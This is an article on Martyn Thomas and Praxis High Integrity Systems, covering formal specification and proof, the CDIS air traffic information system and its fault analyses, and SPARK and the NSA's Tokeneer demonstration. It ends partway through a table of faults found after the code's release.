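# Martyn Thomas and Praxis High Integrity Systems: formal methods in industrial practice

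## Martyn Thomas, Praxis and the case for mathematical software engineering

Martyn Thomas (born 1948) is a British software engineer who founded Praxis with David Bean in Bath, England, in 1983. Praxis wrote software under contract for computer makers, government bodies and industry. It became known for using formal methods on ordinary commercial work, which few other firms did. Formal methods use mathematically precise notations to specify software and reason about it. This is close to the definition in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020), which Thomas wrote with Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who helped create one of the notations. Thomas left Praxis in 1997, and the part of the firm that used formal methods carried on under other names and owners, so its record is partly the work of the engineers who stayed.

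### Specifying, proving and testing

Suppose an airport screen lists the flights due to arrive, and an operation adds one flight to the list. A customer might ask for this in a single sentence, such as "The operator shall be able to add a flight." An engineer writing a formal specification turns that sentence into two conditions. The precondition, which must be true before the operation runs, is that the flight is not already on the display and the display has a free line. The postcondition, which the operation guarantees afterwards, is that the display holds every flight it held before, plus the new one, and nothing else.

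In symbols, let *display* be the set of flights on the screen, *f* the new flight and *max* the number of lines available:

> precondition: *f* ∉ *display* and #*display* < *max*
>
> postcondition: *display*′ = *display* ∪ {*f*}

The sign ∉ means "is not a member of", # counts the members of a set, ∪ joins two sets, and the prime marks the value after the operation. All of this is elementary set theory. VDM and Z, the two most important notations in the Praxis story, both describe a system in this way, as data and the operations on it, though they lay out the formulas differently.

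Writing the conditions down shows that the customer's sentence left open what should happen when the screen is full. The system could refuse the new flight, drop an old one or start a second page, and the engineer has to ask which before anyone writes any code.

Specifying means only stating what the operation must do. Proving means showing by logic that something follows from what the engineer has stated. Suppose the designer wants to be sure that the display never overflows. Before the operation the count is below *max*, and because the flight is new, the count rises by exactly one, so afterwards it is at most *max*. This argument covers every flight and every display. A proof about code works the same way but takes many more steps. It shows that whenever the precondition holds, running the program makes the postcondition true. Testing means running the program. For example, a tester adds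 one flight to a display that has four and checks that five appear. The test covers only that case, but it also exercises the real machine and screen, whereas a proof rests on the assumption that they work.

A team can do any of these without the others. Praxis's early projects mostly used formal methods for specification, followed by ordinary coding and testing. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification is what the users need, a question Jones and Thomas concede is "a huge challenge".

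### Why Thomas distrusts testing

Thomas's case for mathematical software engineering starts from the limits of testing. In *Should We Trust Computers?* (Thomas, 2015), a public lecture at Gresham College in London, he describes a program that computes 1/(a − b) for two whole numbers. The program can pass a million tests and still fail the first time a equals b, because it then tries to divide by zero. When people say a failed system "wasn't tested enough", Thomas suggests asking them how much testing would have been enough.

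If the computer stores each of this program's two numbers in 32 bits, each can take 2³² values, and the pair can take 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Teaching slides from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano give the same count for multiplying two such numbers. At a billion tests a second, testing every combination would take about 585 years. Random sampling helps very little. The two numbers are equal in about one pair in 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have roughly one chance in 4,300 of triggering the fault.

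Exhaustive testing does work for smaller problems. Course notes from York University describe a square-root function with a single 32-bit input, for which testers ran all 4,294,967,296 values in six minutes. They found two errors, neither of them near a boundary, where testers usually look first. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes another exception, in which a tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a program correct for one member of a class is correct for all of them, and then runs one test per class. A good tester facing 1/(a − b) would do something like this and try a = b straight away, but would find that case by analysing the formula, and Thomas wants more of that analysis.

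Thomas overstates the point when he says that a million passes teach "nothing of value" about the chance of future failure. If the tests resemble the inputs that the program will receive in use, a million passes are decent evidence that failures will be rare. But Thomas mostly has in mind software like air traffic control systems, and a million passes are poor evidence that failures will be as rare as those systems require.

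Thomas would also keep testing. In an oral-history interview, Archives of IT's *Martyn Thomas CBE* (2018), he describes tests as a safety net. He says an error found in testing should shock the team and send them back to find the earlier step that let it through. He compares this with the work of bridge builders, who do the calculations first and expect the bridge to stand, and "don't just chuck up a bridge" and then check whether it falls down.

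Praxis used a more careful version of this comparison thirty years earlier. Its *Annual Review 1987* (1987) says that mathematics lets engineers describe a design without ambiguity and study its behaviour before they build it. It adds that traditional engineers mostly use the mathematics of continuous quantities, while software needs discrete mathematics, such as set theory and logic. That difference strengthens the case against testing. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that works when a − b is 1 and when it is −1 may still fail at 0.

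The analogy is weaker on cost, because a trial bridge costs as much as a real one, whereas a developer can run a trial program many times a day and repair it cheaply. Trial and repair may be good enough for a website. In a later lecture, *How Can Software Be So Hard?* (2016), Thomas similarly accepts that agile methods, in which a team releases a small working program early and extends it in short cycles, can succeed on systems like those the team has built before. He objects to relying on them where the customer needs strong evidence of safety or security.

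### From a computer centre to a company

Most of the evidence about the inside of Praxis comes from Thomas himself, chiefly from the 2018 interview, 35 years after the company began. His account is good evidence of why the founders acted as they did and what they were trying to build. It is weaker on dates and quantities, and it cannot establish how good the software was or what the other side in a dispute was thinking. For example, in 2018 Thomas remembered giving a ten-year warranty on CDIS, an air traffic information system and the firm's biggest early contract, but two years later he and Jones wrote that it was five years. Documents from the time deserve more weight wherever they exist.

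Before Praxis, Thomas ran software development at the South West Universities Regional Computer Centre, a facility on the Bath campus shared by five universities. Bean, a friend from his student days, led the operating systems team there for a time. Thomas built a group of about six people who wrote compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions) and other software under commercial contracts. Then a review of the centre's funding ended with an instruction to close the commercial work. Thomas believed the motive was political, because the group's growth raised awkward questions about why the other universities' computer centres were not doing the same. He proposed a national version to the funding body, which never replied. The University of Bath declined to take over the group.

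He had promised his staff that he would always renew their two-year contracts. So he and Bean, then at the software house Logica, started a company in July 1983. Thomas recalls that five of the six staff joined them. The company also took over the unfinished contracts, which the centre could no longer fulfil. A University of Bath speech conferring an honorary doctorate on Thomas gives a gentler account, in which the size of the contracts risked diverting the centre and Thomas led a spin-out. In both accounts, the centre's commercial success caused the difficulty. Thomas recalls that the company grew to a little over twenty staff after one year and more than seventy after three, helped by a commitment from the computer maker ICL to buy £2 million of work a year for five years.

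Thomas admired the writings of the computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare on mathematical programming, but Praxis's practical expertise in formal methods came from Standard Telephones and Cables (STC), a telecommunications manufacturer where he had once worked. Tim Denvir and Mel Jackson had helped to teach VDM and discrete mathematics there, in a programme that trained more than 200 engineers over two or three years. When STC's management changed, the two moved to Praxis and brought with them a European Commission contract to specify a common environment for programming tools in an extended form of VDM.

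Jones and Thomas write that Praxis abandoned SADT, its earlier diagram-based design method, and adopted VDM and later Z. The change was probably slower than this suggests, because the 1987 review still lists SADT among the methods in regular use. The review also describes Praxis's early formal work, which included using VDM to check that the rules for changing a large administrative database were consistent, and CSP, a notation for processes that run at the same time, to define which operations in an industrial control system could overlap.

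New engineers took the company's own four-day course in VDM or Z, after one day of discrete mathematics. This was enough for a computer science graduate to read a formal specification and begin to understand it. Learning to write a good one took longer, and engineers did this on projects, with experienced colleagues to ask.

The staff also owned much of the firm. Each recruit could buy about £50 worth of shares, and the company lent the money to anyone who did not have it. Thomas presented the management accounts to the staff every month, and they asked hard questions. They argued at length over whether to accept weapons work and decided against it. Martyn Ould, the technical director, tried to define a weapon and had written seven pages when a colleague who had served in the Navy pointed out that the system planning a ship's menus was certainly a weapon. Thomas told Archives of IT that the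 firm was commercially naïve. Profit felt like a dirty word, and the founders were slow to build up reserves.

In 1986 Praxis became the first independent software house to register under BS 5750, the British quality-management standard that later became ISO 9001. The company's 1987 review supports Thomas's recollection of this. Registration meant outside auditors had checked the firm's procedures and whether staff followed them. The auditors did not count faults in the software, and the standard did not require formal methods.

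### Specifying whole systems

Most groups that used formal methods at the time applied them to small, critical components. Praxis specified the behaviour of entire systems, which Jones and Thomas call "unusual if not unique". Figures in Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, help illustrate the difference. IBM used Z to specify fully about 37,000 of the 268,000 new and modified lines of code in one release of CICS, its transaction-processing product. Praxis did the same for 37,000 of the 45,000 lines in its SSADM toolset. CICS was a far larger and older product, so the difference reflects how much each company set out to specify more than how skilled it was.

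Working at this scale caused problems. The notations that could describe a whole system had almost no software tools, so Praxis had little chance to generate prototypes, carry out proofs or produce code automatically. No single notation described both what a system did and how its parts ran side by side, so the engineers had to combine several. Praxis could not expect clients to read Z, so it rewrote its English specifications around the formal ones.

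Outside sources describe the SSADM toolset better than any other early Praxis project. SSADM was the British government's standard method for designing administrative systems, and a commercial client wanted software to support it. Work began in July 1987, and by February 1988 the team had a 350-page specification, in which English text accompanied about 550 schemas (the named blocks of formulas that make up a Z document). Praxis delivered the program in June 1989. The project was the firm's first use of formal methods on a complete development.

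Craigen and Ralston interviewed the team in May 1992. The team told them that the code had been easier to write from the specification than anyone expected and that system testing had found few faults. But Craigen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to Z, to the object-oriented programming language (then still a novelty) or to the team's talent. They give no fault count. The client never put the product into use, for reasons unconnected with the methods, so there is no record of how it performed in service.

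The evidence for claims about productivity was also weak. Praxis recorded about 16.5 lines of code per working day, compared with the 11 that a standard cost model predicted, but the survey calls this comparison almost meaningless without data from similar projects. The team spent 27 per cent of its effort on specification and architecture. It saved some of that effort later, because integration and testing took 14 per cent, compared with 22 per cent on a typical conventional project. Overall effort was about the same.

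The team did not attempt any proofs either. Its only checking tool, which the developers described as "eccentric", checked the Z text for misuse of data types. The project is reasonable evidence that a commercial team could specify most of a system in Z and build from that specification at a normal cost, but it does not show that formal methods made the software better.

### The sale, the split and the later owners

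In 1992 the accountancy and consulting firm Touche Ross bought Praxis. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, valued the offer at £6.51 million and put the staff at 165. Thomas explained that he hoped the sale would spread proper software engineering through a much larger organisation, and that Praxis was facing its first general redundancies in a weak economy. He places the first approach in about 1989, which is probably too early, since Tech Monitor reported that Touche Ross had been looking for an acquisition for only about 18 months. In a separate report, Tech Monitor said that Touche Ross was attracted partly by Praxis's work on a format for distributing one version of a program to many kinds of computer. If so, Touche Ross had reasons for the purchase that had little to do with formal methods.

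Praxis continued its formal work for a while, and in 1994 it took over Program Validation Limited, the company behind SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada with tools for checking and proving code. Touche Ross became Deloitte & Touche in February 1996, according to ICAEW's *Touche Ross*. By Thomas's account, American partners came to dominate the international consulting group, and the safety-critical work terrified them because somebody might sue them in an American court for enormous damages if an air traffic control system failed. The division was also small and they saw no strategic value in it, so they told Thomas to close it.

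Thomas persuaded Deloitte to let him sell Praxis instead, on condition that he did not go with it. Altran, a French engineering consultancy, bought the company in 1997. The professional body IMechE confirms the buyer and the year, but the order to close and the fear of lawsuits come from Thomas's own account. He has since said he wishes he had not sold the company in the first place. He became an independent consultant in 1998, according to Gresham College's *Professor Martyn Thomas CBE*.

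Deloitte kept the rest of Praxis and soon stopped using the name. The division that Altran bought traded as Praxis Critical Systems until a 2004 merger, when it became Praxis High Integrity Systems. In 2010 Altran combined it with SC2, a specialist in automotive systems, to form Altran Praxis, as New Electronics reported in *Altran creates embedded and critical system centre of excellence*. It later became Altran UK, and Altran is now part of the technology group Capgemini, according to Electronic Specifier's *Altran*.

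The SSADM toolset and the CDIS contract date from Thomas's years at the firm, but two of its best-known later projects came after he left. *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'* (Thomas, 2017) dates Tokeneer, a demonstration for the US National Security Agency, to 2002, and the full use of iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers, to 2011. Engineers who stayed at the firm or joined later built both. Thomas has lectured on the two projects and says he admired his former colleagues' work from afar.

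## CDIS: an outside study of an air traffic control project

CDIS was an information system for the air traffic controllers who handle aircraft around the five London airports. It displayed arriving and departing flights, the weather, the state of equipment at the airports, and notes typed in by support staff. Controllers called up this information in pages on a screen beside the radar. The radar picture came from a separate system, so controllers could still see the aircraft if CDIS failed. But they would have lost information such as the current wind at an airport, and a wrong value might have been worse than a blank screen.

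Praxis delivered CDIS in 1992 to National Air Traffic Services (NATS), then part of the Civil Aviation Authority, and controllers began using it in autumn 1993. Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, gives its size as nearly 200,000 lines of C, excluding comments and blank lines. The work took 15,536 person-days, or roughly 70 person-years. The system had to work 99.97 per cent of the time, which allows a little over two and a half hours of downtime a year. Anthony Hall was the chief designer. Hall (2019), in *Aviation*, describes a network of nearly 100 computers, with fault-tolerant hardware in the central processor, the workstations and the communications.

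### Questions before the bid

The contract was worth more than Praxis's annual turnover, so misreading the requirements could have ruined the firm. Before bidding, the team rewrote the customer's requirements as a VDM specification, and Thomas later told Jones that he had "bet the company on VDM".

One rule in CDIS shows the kind of question this can raise. Rezazadeh, Evans and Butler, in *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event-B and Rodin*, describe how the system highlighted certain critical values when they changed, and controllers had to acknowledge the change. An engineer who writes this as an operation has to define exactly which screens are awaiting an acknowledgement. That means deciding whether to include a screen that was showing a different page at the time, and what happens if the value changes again before anyone responds. A programmer would eventually face the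 same questions, but only after Praxis had agreed a price.

Jones and Thomas write that the specification led to over 100 requests for clarification. In his interview with Archives of IT, Thomas said there were over 200 detailed questions and thought they had deeply impressed NATS. Both figures could be right if some requests contained several questions, but both depend on Thomas's memory.

The specification also made a warranty practical, because once both sides had agreed on the specification, they could tell an error in the software from a change in what the customer wanted. Thomas has said in different places that the warranty lasted five years and ten years. Hall also says ten, so ten looks more likely, though neither man cites the contract. Hall adds that the warranty covered only "category 1" defects, presumably those that the project's fault records classed as critical to the operational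 system. The warranty lapsed if NATS altered the software or hired another company to add features.

Thomas recalls that NATS called Praxis back perhaps once to repair CDIS. He also recalls that NATS asked Praxis to retrain NATS staff in restarting the system, because it failed so rarely that they had forgotten how. This suggests that CDIS was very stable, but the account comes from the supplier, and an operator's log would be better evidence.

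### Several notations for one system

The team arrived at its mix of notations by trial and error. It first planned to describe the system from the top down with data flow diagrams, which show what information passes between the parts of a system, and to use VDM for the details. But the diagrams did not define what the information meant, and by the lowest level the engineers were designing the system instead of specifying it. They then tried specifying everything in VDM. This forced them to understand the system well, but VDM gave them no good way to specify response times, screen details, rules that applied to every operation, or what happened when several things occurred at once.

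The final specification had three parts. The team wrote the core, which described what the system did, in VVSL, because it divided a large specification into modules better than VDM. They rejected Z because they found its handling of errors clumsy. The core had 15 modules, which covered such things as the data for each airport, page layout and display devices. The team specified the user interface with pictures and text to show what the screens looked like, and state transition diagrams to show how each user action changed the state of the dialogue. For concurrency, they used CSP to describe the processes and the order of events, and VVSL to define the events.

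The engineers had to divide the design differently. They used VVSL for the application modules, state machines for the processes and CCS for the local network. Like CSP, CCS describes processes that exchange messages, but the engineers preferred it for this more detailed work. They designed the user interface informally, following the style of the IBM software that would run it.

Praxis used the specification long after it was written. Testers derived the system tests from it rather than from the original requirements. When NATS changed a requirement, which happened hundreds of times, engineers could trace the change from the specification to the code it affected. However, readers struggled to get an overview of the documents. Finney counted about 1,200 pages of specification and 2,000 of design, while Rezazadeh and colleagues give 3,000 for the design. The core specification also had too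 few comments in English. Rezazadeh and colleagues later criticised it for building the system up from small details, which prevented readers from seeing the overall behaviour first.

### The proof attempt and the missing proofs

Praxis attempted some proofs for the network software. Finney reports that while trying to prove the CCS design correct, the engineers found a concurrency problem that testing would not have revealed. She does not say what it was. A typical concurrency problem is a deadlock, in which two computers each wait for a message from the other, so neither can continue.

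An engineer proves that a network protocol cannot deadlock by showing that in every state the processes can reach, at least one of them can take another step. The proof fails at any state where none of them can, and the engineer can work out which sequence of messages leads there. A tester would see the failure only if messages happened to arrive in that order, perhaps once in months of running. Testing would therefore plausibly have missed the problem in CDIS, though nobody can check this now.

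Elsewhere Praxis did very little proof. According to Rezazadeh and colleagues, the team applied no formal reasoning to the core specification, partly because there were hardly any tools for doing so on that scale. Praxis had planned to link the specification of the more critical modules to their design by refinement, in which engineers prove that each more detailed description satisfies the one before it. The team wrote the detailed descriptions but dropped the proofs.

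Better tools alone would not have made this plan work, because the design did not, strictly speaking, satisfy the core specification, and no valid proof could have shown that it did. In the specification, a new weather reading reaches every screen at the same instant. In the real system, the reading had to travel across a network, so two controllers could briefly see different values. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, makes the same criticism of refinement in general. Refinement assumes that the design will match the specification perfectly and keep the same operations, but in practice many machines working in parallel may carry out what the specification treats as one operation.

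Hall recounts in *Career History* that he later brought CDIS as a case study to Rodin, a European research project on tools for formal development. Rezazadeh and colleagues rebuilt a subset of the specification there in Event-B, a newer notation. They started with a generic display system and added the airport features through a series of refinements, each with roughly 20 or fewer conditions to prove. To model the network delay, they wrote a second version that kept a history of every change, so the specification itself allowed different screens to show different data. This makes the missing link look more like a limitation of the original approach than a permanent obstacle, although a subset is much easier to handle than the whole of CDIS.

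### Pfleeger and Hatton's comparison

Praxis wanted to know how formal methods had affected its code, and it gave SMARTIE, a research project that assessed software standards and methods, access to the project's records. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) published the analysis in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*. They began with the fault reports from 1990 until delivery in June 1992. They discarded about 900 that described no real problem or repeated an earlier report, which left about 3,000. They then identified the modules that Praxis had changed in response to these reports and sorted the modules by design method. A second set of records covered the period from delivery to June 1994.

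The informally designed modules served as the comparison group. Pfleeger and Hatton labelled the VVSL modules "VDM", and the results were as follows:

| | State machines | VDM | VDM with CCS | All formal | Informal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of delivered code | 19,064 | 61,061 | 22,201 | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Code changes per KLOC before delivery | 13.6 | 25.2 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module in unit testing | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
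| Code changes per KLOC after delivery | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Finney reproduces these results but swaps the line counts and rates of the two VDM groups in the post-delivery table. The table above corrects the swap. Praxis made 44 changes to the 61,061 lines of VDM code, or 0.72 per KLOC, and 9 changes to the 22,201 lines of VDM with CCS, or 0.41 per KLOC.

Before delivery, formal design made almost no difference overall. The VDM modules needed more changes than the informally designed ones, and 78 per cent of formally designed modules needed at least one change, compared with 71 per cent of the rest. Pfleeger and Hatton also checked whether engineers found faults earlier in the formally designed code, as advocates of formal methods often claim, but the result was inconclusive.

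Unit testing, in which engineers test each module separately, found fewer faults per module in the formally designed code. The gap is wider per line of code, at about 2.3 faults per thousand delivered lines for formal design and 6.2 for informal, because the informal modules were shorter on average. But Praxis used a testing tool on the state-machine and VDM code, ran the network code from end to end and tested the informal modules in a test harness. The fault counts therefore depend partly on how well each kind of test found faults. The number of modules is also uncertain, since the unit-testing figures include 692 informal modules and the pre-delivery figures only 469.

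The most impressive result is that, after delivery, the informal code needed nearly three times as many changes per line as the formally designed code. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the two kinds of code had been equally reliable, about 105 of the 185 changes would have been in the formally designed modules, but only 59 were.

The same records fit badly with Thomas's later view that an error found in testing should come as a shock. Code review found 340 faults, unit testing found 725, and system and acceptance testing found about 2,200, or two-thirds of the total. Formal specification may well have prevented many others, but CDIS still depended heavily on testing to become reliable.

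### What else could explain the difference

Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those to its best developers, who might have produced better code with any method. Critical modules may also have been harder to write, which would have made formal design look less effective, but nobody measured either effect.

The informal group included the user interface, where faults are easier to notice. A controller sees a misplaced label at once, but a fault deep in the network software may stay hidden until an unusual sequence of events exposes it. This could help explain why the gap grew after delivery, when the customer's staff began to use the screens. If so, some of the difference reflects how quickly people found the faults rather than how many there were.

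Praxis's contract also required its tests to execute every statement in the program at least once, which probably improved both groups of code. This testing may have helped the formally designed code more if that code was easier to test. In that case formal design would deserve some of the credit, but a project with weaker testing could not expect the same result. Finney also lists team size, the nature of the application and Praxis's general culture among the factors the researchers could not rule out.

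The comparison may also understate the benefits of formal methods, because it groups the modules by how engineers *designed* them, and Praxis had formally specified the whole system. When the researchers analysed the finished code with automated tools, they found that unusually few of its units were highly complex and that the modules depended little on one another. This was true even of the informally designed modules, and the researchers thought the formal specification was probably the reason. If they were right, the specification improved both groups of modules, and comparing the groups does not show that benefit. There was no similar system built without a formal specification that they could have used to measure it.

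Pfleeger and Hatton warn that people tend to think about evaluation only after they have used a new technology, which makes careful measurement difficult or impossible. The CDIS study had this problem too. In his lecture slides *Empirical Software Engineering* (2014), Tian calls it a good example of an empirical study, but notes that it covered one product and did little to trace the root causes of faults. His verdict is "inconclusive, but some indications", which seems fair.

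### Three defect rates for the same system

The rate of 0.58 applies only to the formally designed code. Finney calls it remarkable and compares it with figures for other projects that run from 1.4 to 30 per KLOC. But those are figures for whole projects, so the fairer comparison is with the whole of CDIS, and for that there are three possible rates:

| Items counted | Number | Lines of code | Period after delivery | Rate per KLOC |
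|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Code changes in modules of known design type | 185 | 180,604 | to June 1994 | 1.0 |
| Problems recorded | 273 | about 200,000 | to June 1994 | 1.4 |
| Defects of all kinds, as counted by Praxis | about 150 | about 200,000 | first 16 months | 0.75 |

The first two rates differ because one counts recorded problems and the other counts code changes, and a problem may require changes in several modules or none. The 185 changes also cover only the 180,604 lines that the researchers had classified by design method.

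The third rate comes from a chart of Praxis's projects in Hall's 2007 paper, which shows 0.75 defects per KLOC for 1992. Hall does not define this figure in the chart, but he explains on his website that CDIS had around 0.75 defects of all kinds per KLOC in the first 16 months after delivery. For a system of about 200,000 lines, that implies about 150 defects. The rate is therefore lower at least partly because the count stopped earlier.

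Praxis's figure covers the sixteen months from June 1992 to October 1993, and controllers began to use CDIS at about the end of that period. The figure therefore mostly describes the time when the customer was integrating the system and trying it out, with little or no live operation. Even the longer study includes less than a year of live use. CDIS was still running about fifteen years after delivery, according to Rezazadeh and colleagues, but none of these rates measures its reliability over that time.

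CDIS did well for its time by any of the three counts. A rate of 1.4 would equal that of the best project in Finney's comparison, and a rate of 0.75 would be about half that, though the figures for the other projects may cover different things over different periods.

### Hall's claim about cost

Hall claimed more for the project than Pfleeger and Hatton did. Finney quotes him as saying that formal methods helped Praxis to build the right system and to build it right "at no extra cost". Hall repeats the point about cost in *Papers on Formal Methods*, where he summarises his 1996 article on CDIS, *Using formal methods to develop an ATC information system*. But the article's abstract suggests only that using formal methods on a large system can be practicable and beneficial.

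Pfleeger and Hatton studied faults and did not test the claim about cost, but the effort figures make it believable. Praxis spent 1,274 person-days on the specification, about 8 per cent of the total. A conventional team that wrote no specification would have saved only that 8 per cent directly, and might easily have lost as much by discovering misunderstandings late. However, formal design and training could have added to the cost, and the figure of 1,556 days for design does not separate out the work caused by the notation.

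The whole project produced about 13 lines of code per person-day, close to the 11 that a standard cost model had predicted for Praxis's earlier SSADM toolset. But the two systems were very different, and CDIS had much stricter reliability requirements. Hall's claim that a conventional development would have cost as much is an informed estimate by the system's chief designer. He may be right, but nobody built a second CDIS without formal methods to compare.

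## SPARK and Tokeneer: a demonstration that outsiders could inspect

Praxis had few proof tools when it built CDIS. It gained some in 1994, when it acquired SPARK by taking over Program Validation Limited. The best public evidence of what those tools could do is Tokeneer, a small security system that Praxis engineers built several years after Thomas left.

### From Southampton to Praxis

SPARK began with a group at Southampton University, where Bernard Carré was using graph theory to analyse how data moves through a program. The group's first tools, called SPADE, worked on a small subset of Pascal. The group then turned to Ada, which the US Department of Defense had sponsored to replace its many incompatible languages. Jones and Thomas report that Carré and Trevor Jennings informally defined the SPADE Ada Kernel, or SPARK, in 1987, and that a formal definition in a variant of Z followed in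 1994. Carré founded Program Validation Limited, whose staff joined Praxis when he sold the company.

The Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK in the early 1990s for its most critical software. At first it used only the restricted language and the data-flow checks, because the provers and computers of the time were too weak for more.

### What SPARK leaves out

SPARK omits the features of Ada that make it hard to work out from the text what a program does. Pointers are the best example. Two pointers can lead to the same piece of memory, so an assignment through one changes what the other sees, and nothing in the assignment shows this. SPARK had no pointers until 2019, when its designers allowed them on the condition that only one name owns the data at a time. SPARK also stopped functions from changing variables as a side effect. Without that rule, the value of f(x) + g(x) could depend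 on which call the compiler put first.

The tools then analyse data flow. They work out which variables each procedure reads and writes, and report any variable that the program might read before giving it a value. In the version that Praxis used for Tokeneer, programmers also stated in special comments how each output depended on the inputs, and a tool compared these statements with the code. The comparison can reveal, for example, that a secret key affects a message that should not depend on it.

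### Proving that a number cannot overflow

Dross (2022), in *The Work of Proof in SPARK*, explains the next step with a procedure called Increment, which adds 1 to an integer X. On a typical machine the largest integer is 2,147,483,647, which Ada calls Integer'Last. Adding 1 to that number causes an error, so the programmer writes a contract to exclude it:

> precondition: X ≠ Integer'Last
>
> postcondition: X > X'Old

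X'Old is the value before the call. From the contract and the single line of code, X := X + 1, the tools generate verification conditions, which are formulas that must hold for every possible input. If *x* is the starting value, they amount to:

> if −2,147,483,648 ≤ *x* ≤ 2,147,483,647 and *x* ≠ 2,147,483,647, then *x* + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647
>
> under the same assumptions, *x* + 1 > *x*

Both formulas are true. The precondition limits *x* to at most 2,147,483,646, so the sum still fits. Without the precondition, the first formula fails when *x* is 2,147,483,647.

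If another procedure sets X to 0 and calls Increment twice, X clearly ends up as 2, but SPARK cannot prove the second call safe. It checks each procedure separately and relies only on the contracts of the others. Increment's contract guarantees only that X is greater than 0 after the first call, which does not rule out 2,147,483,647. The programmer has to strengthen the postcondition to X = X'Old + 1, and then SPARK can prove both calls safe.

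SPARK can handle large programs because it checks procedures separately, but this requires programmers to write precise contracts. A proof may fail because the program has a real error, a contract is too weak, or the prover could not settle a true formula in time. The provers have improved greatly. Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, quotes a paper by Rod Chapman and Florian Schanda on SHOLIS, a Praxis system for helicopter landings on ships. The original proof run took weeks and left 2,200 conditions unproved, while a run with newer tools on a 2013 computer took about 11 minutes and left 440.

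### Why the NSA commissioned Tokeneer

Governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven assurance levels, to assess the security of computer products. Level 5 requires a semi-formal design, and level 7 a formally verified one. Many in industry considered level 5 and above too expensive. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked Praxis to build a system to level 5 and record what it cost.

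The agency already had a research system named Tokeneer, which controlled entry to a secure room of workstations. A user inserted a smartcard at the door and put a finger on a reader, and the door unlocked if the checks succeeded. Praxis redeveloped one component, the ID Station, which decided whether to unlock the door. SPRE, an American testing firm, supplied software that imitated the door, the card reader and the other devices. Praxis also simulated the fingerprint matching and cryptography, so the project tested a way of developing software rather than a complete security product.

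### One requirement from start to finish

Praxis used its standard process, Correctness by Construction. Barnes, who worked on Tokeneer, describes its main rules in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (2011). Engineers use notations with exact meanings, move from one document to the next in small steps, and check each step before taking another. The process does not require particular tools. Barnes says much of the benefit comes from the writing itself, before any tool runs.

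The door lock requirement shows how this worked. In outline, the ID Station may unlock the door only if it holds the card of a properly identified user or of an administrator with the role of guard.

**Requirements.** On the first day the team settled which decisions belonged to the core software and what it could assume about the door, the latch and the certificates on the cards. It then worked through successful and failed entries with the customer. Separately, it wrote the security requirements in Z, without describing the rest of the system. A simplified version of the lock requirement would be:

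> if the latch was locked before an operation and is unlocked after it, then the user's card is valid or a guard's card is present

The specification described, in about 100 pages of Z and English, everything the station did that a user could observe. To prove that it meets the lock requirement, an engineer finds every operation that can unlock the latch and shows that each can happen only when one of the two cards is present. The team did not finish such proofs for all six security properties, and left out the proof that only an administrator can change the configuration.

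The design, a second Z document, added internal detail to the specification. For example, it described a certificate as a stream of bits, where the specification had treated it as an abstract object. The engineers proved only a sample of the steps between the two documents. They also assigned each part of the design to a SPARK module. Partway through the design stage, the NSA deliberately changed the requirements so that a user whose card still carried a valid authorisation could enter without another fingerprint check. The lock requirement therefore had to accept either the authorisation or a fingerprint check as evidence.

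The engineers wrote some of the security properties into the code as contracts. One of these properties, still visible in the published program, is that an administrator overriding the lock must be a guard. The tools generated verification conditions from the contracts and from checks for run-time errors. Croxford (2006), in *Industrial case study*, reports that the tools proved 93 per cent of these conditions automatically.

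The team derived its system tests from the Z design and skipped separate module tests. Croxford says the tests executed every statement and every branch. But Barnes writes that the team would "ordinarily" have collected such coverage figures, which implies it did not on Tokeneer. Her account looks more reliable, because a fault that coverage figures could have exposed turned up later.

### What the project cost and what the testers found

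*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the project over a year. Development took nine months of that year, according to *Security by Construction* (Cooper, Widmaier and colleagues, 2004). The team wrote 9,939 lines of core Ada, plus 3,697 lines of support software that connected the core to the simulated devices.

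The project's best-known figure, 38 lines a day, comes from dividing 9,939 lines by 260 days. This slightly understates the team's speed, since the 260 days include about 42 spent on support software. There is a larger distortion in the other direction, because SPRE did much of the system testing and its time is not in the total. System testing therefore took only 4 per cent of the effort, compared with about 25 per cent on other Praxis projects. At the usual 25 per cent, the project would have taken about 333 days and the rate would have been about 30 lines a day, which is still good for software of this kind.

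Cooper and colleagues also list 16,564 lines of "SPARK annotations", but just over half of these are ordinary comments for human readers. Barnes counts 6,036 lines of data-flow annotations and 1,999 lines of proof annotations, which leaves 8,529 lines of comments. The engineers therefore wrote less annotation than code, with about one line of proof annotation for every five lines of code.

SPRE tested the core by simulating a year of use in a couple of weeks, including rare events such as the clocks changing. It logged two failures that counted, both omissions from the user manual. A review board ruled some other failures outside the project's scope. Barnes and colleagues conclude with 90 per cent confidence that reliability exceeded 0.9999, but only for the pattern of use that SPRE simulated. They also report zero defects since delivery, which was true at the time.

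### What outsiders found

Praxis released the specifications, proofs, tests and code in October 2008 with the NSA's permission. Within about a year the list of known faults in the core had grown to five:

| Fault | How it came to light | What the team had proved | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow when reading a time limit | Praxis re-ran the proof tools, August 2008 | Other run-time checks, but not overflow | Could crash the station with the door open |
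| Failed deletion of a log file goes unrecorded | Spinellis read the code, October 2008 | Not the relevant security property | Could hide a fault in the audit log |
| Key search tests the wrong variable | CodePeer, an analysis tool, August 2009 | Everything in the contract, which promised nothing | Unclear |
| Function ignores its own input | Newer Ada compiler | Nothing: engineers had hidden this code from the SPARK tools | None in the present program |
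| Branch that can never run | CodePeer, September 2009 | Each procedure separately, which could not reveal this | None |

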